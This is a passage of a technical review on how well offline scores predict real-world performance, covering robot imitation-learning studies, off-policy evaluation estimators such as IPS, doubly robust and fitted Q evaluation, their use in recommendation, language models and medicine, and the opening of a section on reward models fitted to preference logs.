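*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) reports a more detailed comparison on a real robot. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball placed among two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 human demonstrations. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 started from pretrained models that combine vision, language and action. Cowling also trained a second version of Diffusion Policy on demonstrations that left out the idle moments before the person began to move.

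Across these five model lines, 82 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) made a total of 930 attempts on the robot. For the offline score, Cowling compared each policy's joint commands with the demonstrator's on 25 demonstrations kept out of training. This score, the action error, is the average absolute difference between the two sets of commands over the steps the robot would carry out before planning again.

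| Model line | ρ between error and success | ρ expected from the number of demonstrations alone | ρ among checkpoints with equal numbers of demonstrations | Attempts in which the arm never started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 | 0% |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 | 0% |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 | 47% |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed data | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 | 9% |
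| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed data | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 | 96% |

Within each line, lower error went with higher success. But more demonstrations improved both, and the number of demonstrations predicted success about as well as the error did. Among checkpoints with the same number of demonstrations, no correlation was statistically significant. Most checkpoints had only ten attempts, so their success rates are uncertain by about 15 percentage points, and small differences would be hard to detect.

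Some differences were too large to explain by chance. Four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts, although their action errors differed by only about 1%.

At 200 demonstrations, error and success had a rank correlation of ρ = +0.90 across the five lines, so the lines with lower error generally succeeded less often. Diffusion Policy trained on untrimmed data had the lowest error in the study and succeeded in 3 of its 110 attempts. With only five lines, though, 10 of the 120 possible orderings would give a correlation at least this strong in either direction, so chance alone would produce one about 8% of the time.

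The lines also differ in how many future steps the error covers. Cowling scored each policy over the number of steps it carries out before planning again, which is 100 for ACT, 50 for SmolVLA and π0.5, and 24 for Diffusion Policy. Predictions get worse further into the future, so Diffusion Policy has an advantage unrelated to skill. If the error grew in proportion to the number of steps ahead, the average over 100 steps would be about four times the average over 24, even for two equally good policies.

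SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly because their horizons match. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%. Almost all of the difference in success rates came from attempts in which SmolVLA's arm never left its resting position. In attempts where the arm moved, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 73%.

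The most common failure in the study was a policy never starting to move. No demonstration contains this failure, because the human always moved. The closest recorded moments are the idle ones at the beginning, when holding still is correct, so a policy that never starts gets them right. Removing these moments from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success in matched comparisons from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, while its offline scores became slightly worse. The two versions use different test frames, so their offline scores aren't strictly comparable, but the scores didn't reflect such a large improvement.

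Lighting also contributed, because the room was dimmer during the robot trials than during the demonstrations. In a separate test, Diffusion Policy checkpoints trained on untrimmed data started in 16 of 50 attempts under brighter light and 2 of 50 in dim light. Held-out demonstrations recorded in the original light can't reveal this problem.

Among SmolVLA attempts in which the arm started, action error correlated with success at ρ = −0.81. It barely predicted whether the arm would start (ρ = −0.18), so Cowling recommends reporting the rate of starting separately from success after starting. The −0.81 correlation may partly reflect the number of demonstrations, because action error follows that number almost exactly and Cowling doesn't separate the two for these attempts.

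The validation loss that developers watch during training was even less informative for some models. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn by removing noise added to demonstrations, and their loss measures how well they do this at every noise level. On held-out demonstrations, this loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error in the final actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every run a tenth of the way through.

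### Searching for a better offline metric

One response to these failures is to try many offline metrics and keep those that work. Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, using 281 policies from seven families and about 1,700 real trials. A five-fingered robot hand had to unplug a network cable from one socket and plug it into another, usually with separate policies for the grasp and the insertion.

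For each tested checkpoint, Abbas and colleagues calculated 67 metrics on held-out demonstrations, including validation loss, distance from the recorded actions, uncertainty and smoothness of movement. With so many metrics, some would appear to predict success by chance. The group therefore corrected for the number of comparisons and required each correlation to keep its sign when they removed any single policy.

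Five metrics passed, but only for predicting insertion among 21 checkpoints of one policy family, iDP3, which takes 3D point clouds as input. They measured the speed, length, directness, jerkiness and high-frequency motion of the predicted path. Their correlations with success ranged from −0.70 to −0.80, so policies that planned shorter, smoother movements inserted the plug more often. The five also correlated with one another at 0.82 or more, so they are effectively one measure of smoothness. When the predictions were jerky, the robot hovered and misaligned the plug at the socket.

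Validation loss correlated at +0.08 with insertion success for the same checkpoints. No metric predicted grasping success, perhaps because grasps fail on first contact and replayed observations don't show what happens when the robot's own hand touches the plug. No metric predicted success across groups that mixed camera-based and point-cloud policies.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, calculate the error only during the parts of a task that require precision. A robot can carry a bottle along many routes, but it has to grip it precisely. Plain squared error gives each moment equal weight, so harmless differences in the route can hide a bad grip. They have an AI agent watch each demonstration and mark the critical intervals, such as contact, grasping and fine alignment. They also apply the smoothing that the robot would use in operation and allow small differences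 in timing.

Across 27 checkpoints in simulation, the new metric correlated with success at ρ = −0.87, compared with −0.61 for plain error. Restricting plain error to the critical intervals strengthened its correlation to −0.78. The checkpoint with the lowest plain error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points below the best. The checkpoint that scored best on the new metric also had the highest success rate.

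The real-robot results were less consistent. Each task had only four policies, trained on different numbers of objects and settings. For pouring water in new environments, the new metric ranked the policies perfectly, while plain error had a ρ of −0.80. For unplugging a cable in new environments, both metrics had a ρ of +0.40, which is the wrong sign. Different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations for that task, so a policy could score badly just for moving differently from the people in the validation set.

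Scoring only critical intervals wouldn't have solved Cowling's main problem either. Leaving out the idle opening would stop the metric from rewarding stillness, but it wouldn't test whether the arm starts moving.

### When a policy looks robust offline

Offline tests can also measure how strongly a policy reacts to errors in its sensors. Malili (2026) found in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* that this measure can be misleading. Malili trained simulated robots to handle a can or a nut while adding random errors to the object's reported position, as developers often do to keep a policy from relying too heavily on its sensors.

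The policies learned to use another clue. A human demonstrator moves the gripper toward the object, so the gripper's position reveals roughly where the object is. Malili calls this clue an anchor. The policy's response to a sensor reading is then

α = V / (V + s²),

where s² is the variance of the added noise and V is the variance of the error in the anchor. If α is 0.25, a 10 mm sensor error moves the policy's estimate of the object's position by 2.5 mm. Malili measured about this value for diffusion policies on the can task with 12 mm of noise, where the anchor's typical error was about 7 mm.

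A policy whose low α makes it look robust on recorded data can still react strongly to a lasting sensor error in use, because it then moves the gripper itself. If a sensor reading stays 10 mm too far left, the policy steers left, and the gripper's new position seems to confirm the mistake. Fifteen policies were competent enough to test and had an α low enough to show a difference. All of them reacted more strongly to a lasting error in closed loop than on recorded data, and eight shifted their aim by at least 80% of the error.

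Diffusion policies with a low α also did worse when their sensors were perfect. On the can task, policies trained without noise succeeded 100% of the time, while those trained with 6, 12 and 24 mm of noise succeeded 88%, 65% and 22% of the time. The policies trained with 24 mm of noise had looked the most robust offline, with an α of only 0.09. The pattern was much weaker for a simpler type of network.

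Malili noticed the link between α and success only after seeing the data, then tested it on new diffusion policies trained with 9 and 18 mm of noise. Before the new policies were run, a curve fitted to the earlier ones predicted success rates of 76.0% and 40.2%. The actual rates were 75.8% and 37.5%. An offline measurement can therefore predict closed-loop performance well if it has first been calibrated on rollouts of similar policies. However, the amount of training noise predicted success equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that a low α caused the failures.

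### Rankings within and across model families

The evidence only partly supports the idea that offline scores predict performance better among versions of one model than across different models, even though comparing versions removes many differences in architecture, sensors and scoring. In the table, the desired correlation is negative for errors and positive for scores.

| Study | Within one model family | Across families |
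|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Not tested | Rule-based score: ρ = 0.90 for eight methods |
| Zhao and colleagues | The newer DiffusionDrive is better offline and worse in closed loop | Correlation falls as the simulation outlasts the plan |
| Aich and colleagues | Uncertainty-weighted error: correlation of 0.69 in strength | Not tested |
| Cowling | Action error: ρ from −0.23 to −0.88, about what the number of demonstrations predicts | Action error: ρ = +0.90 for five model lines |
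| Abbas and colleagues | Smoothness: r from −0.70 to −0.80, for insertion in one family | No reliable metric |
| Huang and colleagues | Plain error: ρ = −1.00 when training length varies, +0.90 when the amount of data varies | Plain error: ρ = −0.50 for three architectures; critical-interval error: −1.00 |
| Malili | Lower sensitivity to sensor errors goes with lower success in diffusion policies | The link is much weaker in the simpler network |

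How well offline error predicts closed-loop performance seems to depend more on what changed between two versions of a policy than on whether they belong to the same family. Offline error is most useful when one version has simply learned more from the same kind of data. Wang and colleagues cite a study from the driverless-car company Waymo in which offline loss and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve within one architecture as data and computing power grew. The relation did not hold across architectures. Offline error is less useful when the versions differ in random seed, in the idle moments in their data, or in whether a developer trained them against the offline score.

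Results are mixed even for policies trained on different amounts of data. In Cowling's study, more demonstrations lowered the error and raised success in every model line. In the simulated tasks of Huang and colleagues, plain error correlated with success at +0.90 across five amounts of data, so the better policies tended to have higher error. With the critical-interval metric, the correlation was −0.70, which has the expected sign. The two studies used different robots, tasks and ways of averaging the error, and neither shows which of these differences explains the disagreement.

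A metric with a strong rank correlation can also fail to select the best policy. When Huang and colleagues tested policies on skills absent from training, their metric had the strongest rank correlation, at −0.69, but the policy it selected was 12 percentage points worse than the best. A simpler metric that adjusts for the size of each movement had a correlation of −0.67 and selected the best policy.

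A developer can reduce this risk by testing several of the highest-scoring policies in closed loop, instead of only the top one. On NAVSIM, a shortlist of two would have included SparseDriveV2, the best of the eight methods on Bench2Drive. A shortlist would have failed in Cowling's study, where ACT had the highest action error of all the model lines and so would have been tested last on the robot, yet it succeeded in 37 of 40 attempts with 100 demonstrations.

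## Can logs from one policy show how another would have done?

Off-policy evaluation estimates one policy's return from the recorded results of another policy's actions. It can be very accurate for single decisions if the logging policy chose partly at random. It is much harder when rollouts are long, when the logging policy rarely tried some actions, or when the reasons for its choices weren't recorded.

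### Single decisions

A website that picks a headline article for each visitor makes one separate decision per visit. Its log shows whether the visitor clicked on that article, but not whether they would have clicked on another. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, dealt with this gap on Yahoo's front page using a method known as replay. The site first has to show articles uniformly at random for a while. The tester then does the following:

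1. For each logged visit, find out which article the target policy would have shown.
2. If the visitor saw that article, keep the visit and record whether they clicked.
3. Otherwise, discard the visit.
4. At the end, divide the number of clicks by the number of visits kept.

With K articles, replay keeps each visit with the same probability, 1/K, regardless of the visitor or which article the target policy chooses. The kept visits are therefore a fair sample of the visits and clicks the policy would have had in live use. For a fixed policy with click rate g, the error is roughly proportional to √(Kg/L), where L is the number of logged visits. Yahoo's log had about 40 million events, with about 20 articles available at any time, so replay keeps about 2 million of them. If the click rate were 4%, the standard error would be about 0.014 percentage points.

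Li and colleagues compared replay with live traffic over ten days and found very similar click rates on each day. They had to count consecutive views as one visit, because people in live use often saw the same winning article several times and might have become less likely to click on it. Replay assumes that visits are independent, so it can't capture this effect by itself.

Replay can also test a policy that learns from clicks, provided it learns only from the visits that replay keeps. But the policy then gets only 1/K of the visitors it would get live, and news articles expire within hours or days, so it has less chance to learn about each one. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) suggests that this is why an algorithm that ignored visitors' characteristics won a news recommendation contest scored by replay.

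Most sites don't choose articles uniformly. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS), also known as importance weighting, works with any known probabilities, as long as the logging policy sometimes takes every action the target policy might take. For n logged decisions, the estimate is

V = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ,  where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|sᵢ).

Here π is the target policy and π₀ is the logging policy. An action gets more weight if the target policy takes it more often than the logging policy does.

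Suppose a site shows article A to 80% of visitors and article B to 20%, and its operators want to estimate the click rate if they swapped the two shares. Of 1,000 visitors, 800 saw A and 40 of them clicked, while 200 saw B and 20 of them clicked. Each view of A gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each view of B gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimated click rate is (40 × 0.25 + 20 × 4)/1,000 = 9%, compared with 6% for the logging policy.

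Self-normalized IPS (SNIPS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This adds a small bias but usually reduces the variance. Replay is SNIPS with a uniform logging policy and a deterministic target policy. Visits where both policies chose the same action get a weight of K and the others get 0, so the SNIPS estimate is the click rate among the matching visits.

### Whole rollouts

The probability of a rollout is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel out of the ratio. What remains is one ratio for each decision so far:

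wₜ = [π(a₀|s₀)/π₀(a₀|s₀)] × … × [π(aₜ|sₜ)/π₀(aₜ|sₜ)].

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) describes the main ways to use these products. Here, wᵢₜ and rᵢₜ are the weight and reward at step t of rollout i, and Wᵢ is the weight after the rollout's last decision.

| Method | Estimate of the target policy's return |
|---|---|
| Whole-rollout weighting | (1/n) Σᵢ Wᵢ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢₜ |
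| Per-step weighting | (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ wᵢₜ rᵢₜ |
| Normalized per-step weighting | Σₜ γᵗ (Σᵢ wᵢₜ rᵢₜ / Σᵢ wᵢₜ) |

Suppose the target policy is deterministic, and the logging policy takes the same action half the time at each of 10 steps. A rollout that matches at every step gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and every other rollout gets 0. Only about 1 rollout in 1,024 matches, so 10,000 logged rollouts include about 10 matches. If the target policy succeeds 70% of the time, a success rate estimated from those 10 rollouts has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

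Whole-rollout weighting can even give an impossible estimate. If 15 of the 10,000 rollouts happen to match and 11 of those succeed, the estimated success rate is 11 × 1,024/10,000, or 113%. Normalizing the weights gives 11/15, or 73%. Per-step weighting doesn't help if the only reward comes at the end, but it does help when rewards come early. A reward after the third decision requires only the first three decisions to match, and they do in about 1,250 of the rollouts.

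Rollout length matters less if the policies are similar. If they agree 98% of the time at each of 50 steps, 36% of the rollouts match throughout.

The effective sample size measures how much usable data the weights leave:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².

*Stable Asynchrony* (2026), which uses the ESS in training language models, explains that the variance is roughly what that many equally weighted samples would give. The ESS is 10 in the ten-step example and 1,000²/3,250, or about 308 out of 1,000 visitors, in the two-article example.

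A low effective sample size (ESS) is a useful warning, but it predicts the actual error only moderately well. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.41 between ESS and error across 540 test settings. The distance between the logging policy and the evaluated policy mattered more than how random the logging policy was. When the two policies preferred different actions, making the logging policy less random increased the share of settings with a typical bias above 10%, from 8% to 32%.

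All of these methods need the logging policy's probabilities. If nobody recorded them, the tester has to estimate them from the logs, which can even improve the result. Suppose the logging policy tossed a fair coin but happened to choose A in 60 of 100 cases. Dividing by the observed 0.6 instead of the true 0.5 corrects for the surplus of A. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) shows that such estimates lower the variance of ordinary and per-step weighting in large samples but add bias in small ones.

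### Fitted Q evaluation

Few long rollouts match the target policy throughout, but many contain individual steps that do. Fitted Q evaluation learns from those steps separately. It estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in situation s and following the target policy from then on. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure:

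1. Start with Q = 0 everywhere.
2. For each recorded step, add the reward to the discounted value of what comes next: y = r + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′). Here s′ is the next recorded situation, and the sum runs over the actions a′ available there.
3. Train a new Q to predict y from s and a.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle, or T times for a task with T decisions.
5. Average the final Q over the recorded starting situations and the actions the target policy would take in them.

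In the ten-step example, this gives about 5,000 relevant records at each step instead of 10 complete rollouts. The method in effect joins the beginning of one rollout to the end of another. This is valid only if the recorded situation includes everything that affects what happens next.

Fitted Q evaluation has low variance, but its bias can be large and hard to detect. Jiang and Li point out that it is generally impossible to tell from the logs how much error comes from a model's inability to represent the true values. Even a model that can represent them may not be enough, because the usual guarantees also require Bellman completeness, which means that the model can represent the targets computed from any Q it can represent.

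A small example shows what can happen without it. Suppose situation 1 always leads to situation 2, which leads back to itself, and there are no rewards. The model has one parameter, v, and predicts a value of v for situation 1 and 2v for situation 2. It can represent the correct answer, v = 0. But if 90% of the records come from situation 1 and γ is 0.9, each round of least-squares fitting multiplies any error in v by about 1.5, and after ten rounds the error is 67 times as large.

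van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, trace this instability to a mismatch. The regression keeps errors small on average over the logged situations, while the update in step 2 is stable only on average over the situations the target policy would produce.

### Doubly robust estimation

A learned value function can supply a first estimate, and importance weights can then correct its mistakes. For a single decision, the doubly robust estimate is the average of

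V̂(s) + w (r − r̂(s, a)),

where r̂ is the predicted reward and V̂(s) is its average over the target policy's actions. In the two-article example, suppose a model correctly predicts a 5% click rate for A but predicts 7% for B instead of 10%. Its estimate for the target policy is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 7% = 6.6%. The 200 views of B have a weight of 4 and an average error of 3 percentage points, which adds 200 × 4 × 3%/1,000 = 2.4%. The total is the correct 9%.

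Jiang and Li extended this to rollouts by working backward from the last decision. With D = 0 after the end,

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ (rₜ + γ Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)),

where ρₜ is the probability ratio for decision t alone. The estimate is the average of D₀ over all the rollouts. It is unbiased if the logging probabilities are correct and Q̂ comes from separate data. If the tester has to estimate both the probabilities and Q̂, the result still approaches the right answer with enough data as long as one of the two models is correct.

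A more accurate Q̂ lowers the variance because the weights then multiply small errors instead of whole returns. This protection disappears if both models are wrong. If the policies differ greatly, the weights can also magnify small errors so much that the correction makes the estimate worse.

### Ratios of state distributions

Multiplying ratios over a long rollout is wasteful if different histories lead to the same situation. Estimators based on state distributions instead use one ratio for each situation-action pair, dω(s, a) = d_π(s, a)/d_π₀(s, a), where d_π and d_π₀ are how often the pair occurs under each policy. The estimated return is (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ dω(sᵢₜ, aᵢₜ) rᵢₜ. If the frequencies change over time, each step needs separate ratios.

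In the heating example, the homeowner's diary contained 95% warm hours and 5% cold ones, while the controller produced 60% and 40%. Warm hours therefore get a weight of 0.60/0.95 = 0.63, and cold hours get 0.40/0.05 = 8. Weighting the hours this way lowers the controller's measured accuracy on the diary from 97% to 79%, the accuracy it achieved in use. Each weight is a single ratio rather than a product of 168 ratios.

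The difficulty is estimating the 60% and 40% without running the controller. van der Laan and Kallus do it in rounds, for a discount factor γ below 1:

1. Guess a ratio for every recorded pair of situation and action.
2. Weight the records by that guess, and use the recorded next situations and the target policy's choices to work out which pairs would follow.
3. Mix these pairs with the target policy's starting pairs, in the proportions γ and 1 − γ.
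4. Fit a new ratio between this mixture and the logs, and repeat.

With exact calculations, each round provably reduces a standard measure of the error to at most γ times its previous value. The method doesn't require Bellman completeness, but its model must be able to represent the true ratio, and the recorded situation must contain everything relevant. A poor model of the ratio introduces bias, and a situation that is rare in the logs but common under the target policy still gets a large and uncertain weight.

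### What no estimator can repair

If the logs never contain an action, two environments that differ only in the results of that action will produce identical logs, and no calculation from those logs can distinguish them. A model can predict the missing results, but the logs can't be used to check the prediction.

The effective sample size doesn't detect this problem. Suppose a site showed A to all 1,000 visitors, and the target policy would show B to 90% of them. Every visit gets a weight of 0.1, and because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the full 1,000, although the log has no information about B. The average weight is a better clue, because it should be close to 1 and here it is 0.1, but normalizing the weights hides this.

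When coverage is incomplete, van der Laan and Kallus estimate only the reward the target policy would collect before it first reaches a state-action pair the logs don't cover. If rewards are never negative, this gives a lower bound on the policy's return.

Unrecorded causes of past actions are as serious a problem and harder to notice. Suppose doctors give a drug to 80% of severely ill patients and 20% of mildly ill ones, and the two groups are equally large. The drug lowers the death rate from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Yet 25% of treated patients die, compared with 16% of untreated patients, because most of the treated patients were severely ill. If the records omit severity, an estimator will predict a 25% death rate for a policy that treats everyone, when the true rate would be 17.5%. More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without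 correcting this error.

Long horizons impose a third limit, which Jiang and Li put in a formula. They make no assumption that different histories can lead to the same state, and the only reward comes at the end. The variance of any unbiased estimate from n rollouts is then at least

(1/n) Σₜ E[ wₜ₋₁² · Var(V(sₜ)) ],  t = 0, 1, …, T.

The weight before the first decision is 1, V(sₜ) is the expected return from step t onward, and each variance is conditional on the earlier history and action. In the ten-step example, the average squared weight at the end is 1,024. If all the randomness comes at the end and the target policy succeeds 70% of the time, the bound is 1,024 × 0.21/10,000, which again gives a standard error of about 15 percentage points, even with a perfect Q̂.

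Stronger assumptions can remove this limit, but some that look strong are not enough. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) assumes that the true values are a linear function of known features and that the logs cover those features well. Ordinary regression then works for a single decision, but the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett, 2021) proves a related result for tasks that never end. With d features and a discount factor γ such that dγ² > 1, the worst case needs exponentially many samples in d, but a moderate number is enough if the target policy's situations are close to the logged ones.

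Even short tasks can require a very large number of logged samples. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021) constructs tasks with three decisions, good coverage and a model class that contains the true value function. The number of samples needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of possible states, which can be arbitrarily large. These are worst cases, and ordinary tasks may be much easier, but a tester usually can't tell from the logs which kind they have.

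### Accuracy in simulation, robotics and teaching

Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments, with horizons from 2 to 1,000 decisions, and found that none was consistently best. The most successful, a hybrid that shifts from doubly robust estimation to fitted Q evaluation partway through a rollout, came within 10% of the best result in only 30% of conditions. Fitted Q evaluation did so in 23.7%, and normalized per-step weighting, the best of the pure weighting methods, in 4.7%. Every method did worse with longer horizons and larger differences between policies. The comparison dates from 2019, so it omits newer estimators such as that of van der Laan and Kallus.

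A developer who only wants to choose between policies needs to rank them correctly, even if the estimated returns are inaccurate. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) tests a way to do this on learned robot grasping policies that choose the action with the highest Q. It treats Q as a classifier that should give higher values to steps that can still lead to success. The resulting score, SoftOPC, is the average Q over the steps of successful episodes minus the average over all steps. Computing it requires no importance weights or knowledge of the logging policy.

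The group scored 15 models on 4,000 logged real-world episodes, then measured how well the models grasped other objects. SoftOPC had a rank correlation of 0.94 with real success. The standard training error, which measures the difference between Q at one step and the reward plus Q at the next, had a correlation of 0.48. This correlation has the wrong sign, since models with a larger error tended to grasp better. The error can mislead partly because doubling every Q value changes it but doesn't change the robot's choices.

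With 15 models, a rough 95% interval for the 0.94 correlation runs from 0.82 to 0.98. The models' success rates ranged from 17% to 91%, which makes them easier to rank than models with similar rates. The score also did worse when outcomes were more random. In a simple decision tree where the environment replaced the chosen action with a random one 60% of the time, its correlation was only 0.18. SoftOPC also doesn't show whether the best model succeeds often enough to deploy.

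Teaching offers a less reassuring case. Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, used four sets of tutoring records to evaluate policies that choose the difficulty of a student's next exercise. The reward is zero for a wrong answer and rises with difficulty for a right one. For ASSISTments 2009, the result depended on the estimator:

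| Policy | SNIPS | Doubly robust | Student model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tutor | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.651 |
| Best policy according to the student model | 0.537 | 0.623 | 0.787 |
| Policy trained to maximize SNIPS | 0.686 | 0.693 | 0.658 |

The student model predicts a student's chance of a right answer from one number for ability and one for difficulty. The model estimates that the policy it ranks highest is much better than the existing tutor, but the two estimates that use importance weights put that policy below the tutor. Girard and colleagues found that the model's predictions fit this dataset much worse than the other three. They conclude that the records don't support the gains it predicted from harder exercises.

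A larger dataset from Pix, a French digital skills platform, allowed estimates to be compared with a reference value of 1.981 for the tutor's final version. IPS gave 1.781, about 10% too low, and SNIPS gave 2.171, about 10% too high, because the logs pooled 30 rounds in which the tutor's choices had changed. The best new policy had an estimated gain of 39% over the tutor. Nobody has tried it on students, and the reward measures success on hard exercises, which may not be the same as learning.

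The evidence is stronger for recommendations, where one decision doesn't affect the next. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (Jeunen, 2025) used logs from the fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had run both a random policy and the target policy, so the target policy's true click rate was known. The paper combined several estimators, accounting for correlations between their errors. The resulting confidence interval was 47% as wide as the best single estimator's and still contained the true value.

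### Language models

A language model's response may contain hundreds of tokens, the short pieces of text it generates one at a time. *OTROPE* (2026) notes that the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens, so small differences between two models can accumulate until their responses barely overlap. These probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested importance weighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. It evaluated five policies, including a copy of the logging policy and one that was deliberately unhelpful, and used GPT-5's judgments as the true scores. SNIPS ordered 38% of policy pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the data to over 80%, but still ordered only 47% of pairs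 correctly. Generating new responses and scoring them with a cheaper model calibrated against GPT-5 ordered 94% correctly. A doubly robust combination of logs and new responses did no better.

Landesberg and Narayan blame coverage. They consider the region that contains a share α of the target policy's responses and a share β of the logged ones, and prove that the standard error of importance weighting is at least

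(σ/√n) × (α/√β) × √(1 + χ²),

where σ is the smallest amount of noise in the scores within that region and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their responses inside it. In their test, α was 0.9 and β ranged from 0.19 to 0.49. The coverage term α/√β is then only between 1.3 and 2.1, while the total increase they report is 24- to 61-fold. Most of it therefore seems to come from differences within the region.

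Unreliable probabilities make this worse. The weights for the copy of the logging policy should all have been 1, yet its effective sample size was only 26% before smoothing.

Selecting among many responses has a similar effect. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses and a scoring model picks one. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) evaluated this method using stored responses to 3,973 school mathematics problems. The effective sample size fell from 3,973 at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256 and 10 at N = 512, because the scoring model would rarely pick a logged response over hundreds of others.

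Weighting is more practical when the policy makes a few broad choices instead of choosing every token. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats each turn as one choice of tool and conversational style. It estimates the value of single turns and doesn't claim an unbiased estimate for a whole conversation, so its results can miss the harm from a style that pleases users now but makes them leave later.

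A developer can usually generate new responses to old prompts, so evaluating single replies doesn't require reweighting the logged responses. This isn't enough for a long exchange, because the log doesn't show how the user would have replied to the new responses.

### Medicine

Medical researchers can't rerun a policy on past patients, so they depend more on these estimators. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of token probabilities by limiting a language model to 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The model learns from clinicians' choices and gives each combination an exact probability. A second model then chooses among sampled combinations by their predicted long-term value. The policy makes a new choice every four hours.

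On held-out patients, the doubly robust estimate for this policy was 0.214 higher than for the clinicians, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300, and fitted Q evaluation agreed. Both methods use the same patient records, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence. If clinicians reacted to a symptom that the records omit, both estimates could be wrong in the same direction, and the interval doesn't account for this possible bias.

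The E-value is the smallest association an unrecorded cause would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, discusses a 2025 study of more than 14,000 patients with septic shock, which projected 19% lower odds of death if a learned policy chose when to start the drug vasopressin. The usual conversion for a common outcome gives an E-value of 1.46. An unrecorded cause that changed the likelihood of both treatment and death by a factor of about 1.5 could therefore account for the entire projected benefit, and severity of illness could plausibly have an effect that large.

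*Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* found that normalized importance weighting was unstable over long operations, where many weights are multiplied together. It therefore compressed the cumulative ratios with a logarithm and then rescaled them. This makes the estimate steadier, but more data is no longer guaranteed to bring it closer to the target policy's true return.

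Limiting what a policy may recommend is a safer response because it keeps the evaluation closer to the evidence. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* restricts its policy to levels of herbal treatment that doctors had used. The estimates may still be confounded, because patients whose care matched the policy may have had better care overall. The study therefore treats its policy as a hypothesis for clinical trials.

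## What do preference logs say about a model trained on them?

Developers use preference logs to train reward models, which can score any number of new responses. But a reward model that agrees with people on held-out comparisons may be a poor guide for training a policy, because training changes the responses the reward model has to score.

### From comparisons to a reward model

To make a preference log, a developer collects prompts, has one or more models write at least two responses to each, and asks a person or another model to pick the better one. Each comparison usually covers a single turn of a conversation, and the log doesn't record what happens next, such as the user's reply or whether the advice worked. If people prefer a direct answer over a clarifying question, the log can't show whether the question would have led to a better answer two turns later.

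The Bradley-Terry model turns these choices into scores. It gives each response a reward r and assumes that

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),  where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, describes the usual way to fit the rewards, which is to minimize the average of log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))) over the pairs in the preference log. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the chosen response's reward is higher by 1, and 1.31 if it is lower by 1.

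Only score differences between responses to the same prompt affect this loss, so the scores have no absolute meaning. Every response in the log could be bad and the fit would look the same. Indifference and disagreement can also produce the same fit. If 60% of people prefer a to b, the fitted score for a is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, whether everyone finds the two responses nearly equal or 60% strongly prefer a and 40% strongly prefer b.

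### Why accuracy on held-out pairs can mislead

Reward-model accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. Random guessing would get 50%. Like any offline score, this accuracy applies only to what is in the log.

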